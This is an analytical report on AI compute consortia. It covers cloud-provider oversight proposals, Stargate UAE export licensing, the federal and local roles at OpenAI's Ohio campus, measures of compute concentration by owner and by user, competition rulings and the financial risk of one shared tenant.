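Privacy is the most common objection to having cloud providers monitor customers for the government. Customers pay partly for confidentiality, and a provider that monitors them might leak trade secrets or help officials exceed their powers. The proposal limits this risk by covering only the few large companies with enough compute to build the most advanced models, and European privacy law protects people more strictly than companies. The objection is stronger when a workload serves the public, since the provider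 could then encounter users' conversations. Counting a workload's operations doesn't require reading those conversations, but checking training data might. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let a developer prove facts about its data without revealing it, though the TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access can forge such proofs.

Customers might also move to countries with weaker rules. This risk is serious with a developer that rents a few hundred chips, because it could switch providers in an afternoon. A compute consortium cannot move a half-built campus, and OpenAI will owe rent in Ohio for 20 years. But strict rules could affect where a consortium builds its next campus, so the proposal depends on several countries adopting similar rules.

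Conflicts of interest are harder to address. OpenAI accounts for a large part of Oracle's contracted revenue, so Oracle would have a strong reason to overlook a violation by OpenAI. SpaceX might exaggerate a violation by Anthropic, because Claude competes with Grok. Heim and colleagues cover providers that belong to or work closely with an AI developer, and they say a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its own use "internal". But they also suggest that providers could enforce their own safety terms without a law. It would be safer to require providers to report a few measured quantities and let a regulator judge the danger. Their proposal could work this way because it separates verification from enforcement.

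The United States came close to adopting a small part of the proposal. In January 2024 the Commerce Department published a draft rule requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and to report any that trained large models useful for cyberattacks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had called for the reports, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The identity checks kept a legal basis because they also rest on an order Trump signed in January 2021. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

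The proposed rule was meant to catch foreigners renting chips they could not legally import. Even if finalized, it would have had little effect on the largest consortia, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American customers.

The European Union has gone further with the lower layers. Its NIS2 directive requires cloud and data center companies to manage cybersecurity risks and give early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. A separate rule, which Heim and colleagues mention, requires owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT capacity to report their energy use. Neither rule requires a provider to find out what a customer is training.

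### Stargate UAE and the export license

A government that controls the supply of chips can set conditions before a foreign data center opens. The main example is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster near Abu Dhabi. In May 2025, the partners announced that the Emirati company G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. They did not say which layers OpenAI and Oracle would each operate. If the usual division applies, G42 will own the site, Oracle will run the chips and cloud software, and OpenAI will run the workloads.

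The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) notes that people often confuse Stargate UAE with the larger UAE-US AI Campus. Stargate UAE is only the first phase of the campus, which is planned to cover 26 square kilometers and reach up to five gigawatts. The Emirati ambassador to Washington said in May 2026 that the five-gigawatt campus was under construction, but work had begun on only one-fifth of it.

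Construction of the first phase started in 2025, and the ambassador said a first batch of advanced AI chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). He expected the first 200 megawatts "very soon". In late October, The National still expected that capacity before the end of the year but could not tell how far the work had progressed. Everything after the first gigawatt was still only planned.

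Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cites six people familiar with the plans, who described a redesign of the project's later phases. The remaining four gigawatts would probably be split among several sites, some of them underground, with air defenses and extra power and cooling. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. If the sources are right, anyone checking on the chips will have to visit several protected sites instead of one campus.

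Exporters need a license from the US Commerce Department to ship the most advanced AI chips to the UAE. According to Reuters, the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for access to these chips. In November 2025 the department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. It did not publish the full conditions.

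The chips covered by that authorization would not fill the 200-megawatt first phase. If each GB300 counts as one GPU, 35,000 of them would fit in about 490 racks and draw roughly 50 to 70 megawatts. Using the remaining capacity would require either another license for G42 or one for an American company such as Oracle.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the licenses. A license binds the exporter, so Nvidia or a server maker could face civil penalties of up to twice the value of a shipment. Individuals who deliberately break the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. The bureau can send officers to check where the chips went, but it posts few of them abroad. It has less direct power over G42, a foreign company, which it can pressure most effectively by refusing to license the next shipment.

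This pressure should last for some time, because G42 needs chips for another 800 megawatts after the first 200. It will weaken once the cluster is complete and strengthen again when the chips need replacing. It works better against smuggling than against misuse, because an inspector can count the servers in a hall but cannot tell from the count whether a customer is using them to train a model for a foreign military.

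The UAE government could in theory supervise the site as well, but it is not a neutral regulator because it is also a supplier and in effect a partner. G42 belongs to the business empire of Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs MGX, one of the four founding investors in Stargate. State-backed companies plan and supply the electricity, including a new one-gigawatt gas plant for data centers, according to The National.

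### How often operators are subject to foreign law

American operators give the US government a second way to influence a foreign site. A country may regulate its own companies when they act abroad, as well as what happens on its own territory. The US government could order Oracle to keep records in Abu Dhabi or stop serving a customer there, even after every chip had arrived.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) estimated how many data centers outside the United States might be open to this kind of control. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, searched news, government and industry sources when it gave no clear answer, and checked the results by hand. By the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

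For each project they recorded the nationality of any company that ran the data center or provided cloud services in it. Because most projects did not disclose their computing capacity, they used the investment value as a substitute:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including those in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
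| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operated fewer than one in five projects, but those projects made up almost half of the investment. A country can build a data center at home to escape foreign control and still have an American company operating it. Richardson and colleagues put the share of investment with foreign operators at about 53%, but they count Chinese companies in China as foreign. Without those companies, the share is about 49%.

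The study also gives a worldwide figure of about 76%. It starts with an industry estimate that 54% of computing capacity is in the United States, where American law clearly applies, and adds 48% of the remaining 46%. The study describes this as a rough guess. The 54% comes from data on the very large centers of the biggest cloud companies, while the 48% comes from a sample that includes small national projects and some unbuilt ones.

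More than a third of the investment has no identified operator. If American companies operated all of that portion, the worldwide figure would be about 93%. But 76% may be too high because information about Chinese data centers is poor. The sample also ends before the partners announced Stargate UAE, and the largest AI campuses since then may have changed the proportions.

Another problem is that a company counts as an operator whether it runs the building or the cloud software, but only a cloud provider could tell a government much about who is using the machines. The study is therefore better evidence of where Washington could find an American company to give orders to than of what that company could find out about users.

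Such orders can also conflict. If the US government ordered Oracle to stop serving a customer at Stargate UAE, the Emirati government could order it to continue. Oracle would probably obey the US government, because it has far more business to lose in the United States. But G42 would still have the building, and if it also owned the chips, it could look for another operator. Richardson and colleagues treat jurisdiction as a legal basis for a claim that succeeds or fails depending on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between the countries.

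Operators could become more important if export controls become less effective. All the GPUs the study could identify in AI projects were American designs, but other countries may eventually make good substitutes. An American operator would still be subject to American law if it used them.

### The federal part in Ohio

At PORTS-Pike, the US government owns land, provides funds for the gas plant and issues permits. The Energy Department, which owns the former uranium enrichment plant there, offered the site for AI data centers. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with SoftBank and SB Energy to build ten gigawatts of data center capacity and up to ten gigawatts of generation, including 9.2 gigawatts from gas. Three cabinet members attended the announcement, according to AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants for former Ohio uranium site* (2026).

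Official pages give different locations for the campus. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) places the data center on "leased land" at the department's site. SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a notice requesting federal help with permits, places the complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to that site.

The most likely explanation is that the campus covers both private and federal land. Plant Services' *Nvidia secures AI compute capacity at data center campus in Ohio* reports that an August press release described it that way, and Pike County refers to land "at and around" the campus. SB Energy's notice is the better guide to the data center buildings, because a permit application has to identify the land correctly, while the Energy Department's page only briefly introduces a video. The notice also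 calls the private land SB Energy's own property. But it mentions only "several" buildings, so some of the planned 17 could still go on federal land. Neither SB Energy nor the department appears to have published a map showing which ones.

The difference matters because a landlord can negotiate terms that a regulator has no power to impose. On leased land, the Energy Department could ask for a right to inspect the halls or to approve any new owner. On SB Energy's own land, it would need a law or some other agreement. The federal bodies have quite limited roles there:

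| Federal body | Its part in the project | What it can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Leases out federal land | Terms for buildings on that land |
| Commerce Department | Awarded funding to the gas plant under a trade agreement with Japan | Terms for the plant |
| Army Corps of Engineers | Decides on a permit that SB Energy applied for on May 27, 2026 | Construction that affects streams or wetlands |
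| Fish and Wildlife Service | Advises on protected species, including the northern long-eared bat | Measures to protect them |

The US government's largest stake is in the gas plant, which it is to own. AP reports $33.3 billion of Japanese funding connected with the plant. SB Energy does not expect any federal financing for the data center complex itself. Because the plant supplies most of the campus's electricity, the government could try to make the supply depend on safety inspections. SB Energy's lenders would resist any clause that let officials cut off a paying tenant, and nobody has reported one. The government could also use its ownership to keep training running. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said when he announced the project that it would help the United States win "the AI race", and stopping a training run in Ohio would work against that aim.

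The Army Corps permit triggers a review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. The review can delay construction or change where a building stands, but it is not designed to examine what OpenAI might train there.

Local officials have negotiated mainly for money. Under the terms Pike County proposed in November 2026, SB Energy and its partners would pay $120 million by September 2029, even if no building were operating. Once all 17 buildings were open, they would pay about $92 million a year for 15 years. That annual payment is about 0.5% of the rent OpenAI would owe each year for eight gigawatts at SB Energy's average price. The county was still inviting public comment on the terms.

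Ohio's voters could go much further than either the county or the federal agencies. Days before the March announcement, a group of rural residents filed a petition for a statewide vote on a constitutional amendment banning very large data centers. Depending on its wording and timing, a ban could prevent SB Energy from constructing the later buildings, regardless of its agreement with OpenAI.

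## What shared financing does to the concentration of compute

Whether compute consortia concentrate compute depends partly on whether one counts it by owner or by user. At Abilene, for example, Oracle owns the chips but OpenAI uses them, so the choice determines which company the campus's compute is attributed to.

### Counting by owner and by user

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. The index is 10,000 if one company has the whole market and 100 if a hundred companies have 1% each. Under US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

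Suppose five companies each own 20% of the world's AI chips. The concentration index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares, is 5 × 20², or 2,000. One AI developer then rents half of each owner's chips, and the owners use the rest themselves. The developer now uses 50% of the chips and each owner uses 10%, so the index by user is 50² + 5 × 10², or 3,000. Renting can also lower concentration. If one company owned every chip and rented them equally to ten developers, the index would be 10,000 by owner and 1,000 by user.

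Owners set the price of compute and have residual control over the machines, so counting compute by owner matters most to a customer looking for a supplier. Counting it by user is a better guide to how many companies can train the most advanced models.

### The figures for the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 GPU, based on the chip's maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Google alone had about five million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and whatever they rent abroad.

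Nvidia does not publish what each customer buys, but it tells investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide this revenue among the companies, then checks the result against their capital spending. Oracle's share is less certain because few analysts have studied it. Epoch AI infers from Oracle's spending that it accounted for 7% to 8% of Nvidia's AI chip sales in 2025. Epoch AI puts the five companies' combined share at 71% in one post and about two-thirds in another, so the exact level is uncertain, but both show it rising.

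Google's 25% share and Meta's roughly 10% contribute 725 points to the index. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together hold about 36%, which adds between 430 and 750 points depending on how they split it. The other owners add a little more, so the index by owner is probably between 1,150 and 1,600.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the compute that the five largest AI developers used in December 2025:

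| AI developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI estimate is the best supported. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed into chips, assuming that OpenAI's suppliers bought the same mix of Nvidia models as everyone else. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million chips. The Anthropic estimate relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity its competitor had. For Google and Meta, it is difficult to separate the chips used by their AI labs from those used by the systems that choose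 advertisements and videos.

It can also be hard to identify the user. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on machines that OpenAI cannot redirect to research. Epoch AI leaves these machines out of OpenAI's total, but including them could raise it by up to a quarter. Epoch AI does count the machines cloud companies use to serve Claude, because Anthropic pays for them.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses a reference figure of about 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. If that figure is right, the five developers used about 38% of them and would contribute only about 325 points to the index. The total would stay below 950 if no other user had more than 10%. So compute was less concentrated by user than by owner, which is the opposite of the invented example. The large owners rent chips to many customers and use many other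 chips for advertising and search.

The result changes if only the five developers count as the market, on the grounds that nobody else can train comparable models. OpenAI's share is then 28% and the index is about 2,200. Most of the index value comes from the small number of companies rather than from OpenAI's lead, because five equal developers would already give 2,000.

OpenAI and Anthropic may not remain small users for long. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, the two start with 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total, double their share in two and a half years, and hold about 80% within five. Epoch AI doubts that this growth can continue for long, because the two companies would eventually need more chips than the industry can make.

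The ownership figures are also going out of date quickly. Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is about a tenth of all the AI compute that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

### Sites with one owner and another user

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company, so everything Oracle installs for OpenAI adds to Oracle's total rather than OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the Abilene site held 255,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and about 1,019,000 by November 2026. The increase equals more than 40% of all the compute OpenAI used a year earlier.

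The chip owners and users of the five largest data centers in November 2026 show how far the two counts can differ. The sizes come from Epoch AI, and the users from a slightly older list by Epoch AI:

| Data center | Chip owner | Users | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 |
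| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 |

Each site has a different chip owner, and the largest owner has 30% of the compute. But OpenAI and Anthropic each use two of the sites. OpenAI uses between 21% and 37% of the compute, depending on how much of Fairwater Atlanta it uses. Anthropic uses at least 17%, and would approach 47% if it used nearly all of Colossus 2, which is unlikely because SpaceX trains Grok there.

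SB Energy's campuses could change the count of compute by owner. In *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), Epoch AI expected SoftBank to own the hardware in Milam County and Lordstown, based on announcements from 2025. But SB Energy leaves the servers and chips to its customers. If OpenAI buys the chips for Milam County and Pike County, a count by owner will start to show OpenAI as a large owner. If OpenAI leases them, the count may instead credit a little-known finance company.

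Announced capacity can make OpenAI look far more dominant than it is. In April 2026, the seven US Stargate sites had over nine gigawatts of planned capacity, enough to run the equivalent of 20 million H100s, or about as much AI compute as chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Only the Abilene site was running. Counting all seven as running would give OpenAI more than half of the world's compute, but would leave out everything that other companies plan to build.

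Epoch AI initially overestimated the operating capacity at Abilene at 0.6 gigawatts, because four buildings looked finished in satellite images. Oracle then said that only 200 megawatts of IT capacity was running, which matched two buildings, and Epoch AI corrected its figure in *OpenAI Stargate* to 0.3 gigawatts of site power. By September, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of IT capacity. For its November figure of 824 megawatts, Epoch AI assumed that the last two opened on schedule.

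Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by dividing Nvidia chips into deployed, installing and announced. But it counts chips by owner or operator, so Oracle chips used by OpenAI are not counted as OpenAI's.

### Do consortia weaken the largest cloud companies?

One position is that shared financing helps AI developers compete with companies that own far more compute. OpenAI owned almost no chips at the end of 2025 but used about as much compute as Google DeepMind. Without other partners, it would have had to rent from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop competing models. Oracle, CoreWeave and SB Energy gave it alternatives, and its orders helped them raise money to grow.

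If this position is right, the largest cloud companies' share of compute should fall as the new sites open. AI developers should be able to switch suppliers and get better terms, and newer developers should be able to copy the arrangement.

Critics can reply that the deals tie the market to a few firms. OpenAI has reserved nearly all of SB Energy's contracted capacity, so a new AI developer cannot rent it, and AMD cannot sell chips for most of the machines in Nvidia's half of the Ohio campus. Nvidia, Google and Broadcom also use their credit mainly to back companies that buy or use their chips. A developer that none of them backs would pay more for the same building, or fail to get it built.

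Evidence for the critics would include exclusive contracts covering a growing share of new capacity, higher prices for small customers, and few new developers without a supplier's guarantee.

There is little decisive evidence for either position so far. The share owned by the five largest companies rose by eight percentage points in two years, the opposite of what supporters predict. Purchases by Oracle, one of the five, explain only part of the increase, since its estimated share of Nvidia's data center revenue rose from about 5% in 2024 to 7% or 8% in 2025. But the figures end before most of the consortium sites opened, and Nvidia told investors that customers outside the largest five led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026.

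Prices are hard to interpret too. The hourly cost of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Critics would expect such a rise if large developers had taken the supply for themselves. But Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of that year, and a jump in demand of that size would have raised prices under any form of ownership.

OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand onto a site next to Abilene, and Nvidia and Meta reportedly showed interest before Microsoft took it. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that the site will hold nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents by late 2027. Supporters can point out that the capacity went to another buyer instead of staying reserved for OpenAI, though critics can respond that the only buyers reported were among the richest companies in the industry.

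The critics' case also depends on how fast the world's compute grows. The eight gigawatts OpenAI has leased in Ohio equal about half of the combined IT capacity of the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks, but the last of the Ohio buildings are due in 2032. Since 2024, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year. Even if growth slowed considerably, the Ohio campus would be a far smaller share of the total by the time it is finished.

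Both positions may be right, since consortia could increase competition among cloud providers and reduce it among chip makers. OpenAI depends less on Microsoft's cloud than it did in 2024, and several smaller cloud firms have become important suppliers. But many of these sites use Nvidia's chips, and half of the Ohio campus is required to.

### What competition authorities have found

Authorities have mostly studied the older partnerships between AI developers and large cloud companies. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The commission had legally required the companies to provide information.

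The staff found that the cloud companies had gained equity or rights to revenue, along with some rights to consultation, control over decisions or exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could limit other companies' access to compute and skilled engineers, make it costly for a developer to switch suppliers, and give the cloud company sensitive information about a competitor. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the commission's chairman a few days later, dissented from part of the report.

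The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had to decide whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was a merger it could review. UK law recognizes three levels of control. A company has material influence if it can significantly affect another company's commercial policy, for example through a large minority stake and a board seat. It has de facto control if it can in practice determine that policy without owning most of the votes. A controlling interest normally means a majority of the votes. Moving up a level can count as a merger even if no shares change hands.

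In March 2025, the authority decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control. The authority therefore could not review the partnership as a new merger. One reason for the decision was that OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for compute after Microsoft's exclusive right to supply it ended in January 2025. Joel Bamford, an official at the authority, said the decision did not mean the partnership was free of competition concerns.

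A regulator treated OpenAI's access to other suppliers as a limit on Microsoft's power, which is evidence for supporters of consortia. The regulator's reasoning also implies that a supplier can gain influence through a customer's dependence on its compute as well as through votes. A guarantor whose help OpenAI cannot replace could therefore have some influence over OpenAI without owning many shares. But material influence would require an effect on OpenAI's general commercial policy, and a say over the chips in one campus might not be enough.

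Microsoft's case for control weakened further when it loosened its remaining exclusive rights in April 2026. As of December 2026, no competition authority appears to have blocked Stargate or the leases and cloud contracts that replaced it. Merger law fits these arrangements poorly because a lease or guarantee usually leaves both companies independent.

The ordinary concentration index also treats two companies as separate until one takes over the other. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed an adjusted version in 2000. For a non-voting stake, it adds the size of the stake multiplied by the two companies' market shares. In the market of five developers, Google DeepMind has about 26% of the compute and Anthropic about 19%. If Google owned a non-voting 10% stake in Anthropic, the index would rise by 0.1 × 26 × 19, or about 50 points. A full takeover would add about 1,000. The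 increase reflects Google's weaker reason to take customers from a company whose profits it shares. The adjustment does not cover Nvidia's stake in SB Energy, because a chip maker and a site owner are not competitors.

### When one tenant stops paying

Concentration by user also creates a financial risk. Suppose five site owners each have a different tenant, and each tenant has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five tenants fail in the same year is about 3 in 10 million. If all five owners instead rent to one AI developer with the same 5% chance of failing, the chance that they all lose their tenant is 5%. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but when the tenant is shared, its failure hits all five owners at once.

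OpenAI is already such a tenant. It could account for almost half of Oracle's contracted revenue and nearly all of SB Energy's. Nvidia said in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Nvidia could therefore both lose chip orders from several cloud companies and have to pay under its guarantee in Ohio.

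US bankruptcy law would make the loss worse for landlords. A bankrupt tenant can abandon a lease, and the law limits the landlord's claim for future rent to the rent for one year or for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to three years' rent. At SB Energy's average price, the rent on one Ohio building comes to about $23 billion over 20 years. If OpenAI failed just after moving in, the building's owner could claim only about $3.5 billion, and would probably have to share whatever money was left with other creditors. An outside guarantee is valuable largely because of this limit. The limit would not apply to Oracle's claim under a cloud contract, but Oracle would have to deduct what it could earn by selling the capacity to someone else.

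The damage could also spread to OpenAI's competitors. If CoreWeave lost OpenAI's payments and could not pay its landlords or lenders, Anthropic, another CoreWeave customer, might lose capacity even though it had paid on time.

If OpenAI stopped using its compute, the damage would depend on whether other users wanted the machines. OpenAI used about 11% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, so everyone else would have had to use about 12% more to replace it. The world's stock tripled that year, growing by 12% every five or six weeks, so site owners could have found new tenants fairly easily. If OpenAI's share reached 40%, other users would have to increase their use by two-thirds, probably while demand for AI was weak. Empty halls would then push down rents, even for site owners that had never dealt with OpenAI.

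To address hidden connections of this kind, international standards generally cap a bank's exposure to one group of connected borrowers at 25% of its core capital. Under these standards, banks should consider two companies connected if one gets at least half of its income from the other. Once OpenAI starts paying rent, SB Energy would very likely count as connected to OpenAI. Oracle probably would not, even though OpenAI's failure could hurt it badly. The standards also don't apply to the private credit funds and insurers that finance many data centers.

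### Would regulators hesitate?

Once many lenders depend on one AI developer, a regulator might be afraid to restrain it. If officials ordered OpenAI to withdraw its most popular model, OpenAI would lose revenue and might miss rent payments on its data centers. Pension funds and insurers that had lent money for those data centers could then take losses, and the officials would get the blame. OpenAI could point out this risk to the officials without threatening them.

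Something similar happened with banks. Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, told senators in 2013 that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might harm the economy. He later said that no bank was too big to prosecute, and the Justice Department obtained guilty pleas from several large banks in the following years, so the worry probably did more to delay enforcement than to prevent it.

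In November 2025, Sarah Friar of OpenAI suggested that the federal government might backstop the financing of AI chips, then said that the company was not seeking such support. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major AI developers and if one failed, others would take its place. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 support his argument, since none of the five used much more than a quarter of their combined compute. The argument would be weaker if OpenAI and Anthropic came to use most of the world's chips.

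The worry also depends on the kind of regulation. An order to improve security or pause training for a few weeks would hardly threaten OpenAI's ability to pay rent. An order to withdraw a widely used model for a year could, and that might be the order a regulator most needed to give. Officials in Pike County would have their own reason to object, because the county expects yearly payments from the campus. The European Commission would have less reason to worry, since most of OpenAI's planned sites are in the United States.

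It would be hard to prove that financial dependence had made American officials more lenient. The federal government already wants OpenAI's data centers built quickly because of competition with China, so it might hesitate to restrain OpenAI even if the company owed nobody money.

Governments reduced the problem in banking by requiring large banks to plan for their own failure. A similar plan for an AI campus could specify who would pay for power and cooling while the site owner looked for another tenant, and which customers would keep their service. It would also have to specify who would take charge of the model weights, since a bankrupt developer's creditors might want to sell them to the highest bidder.
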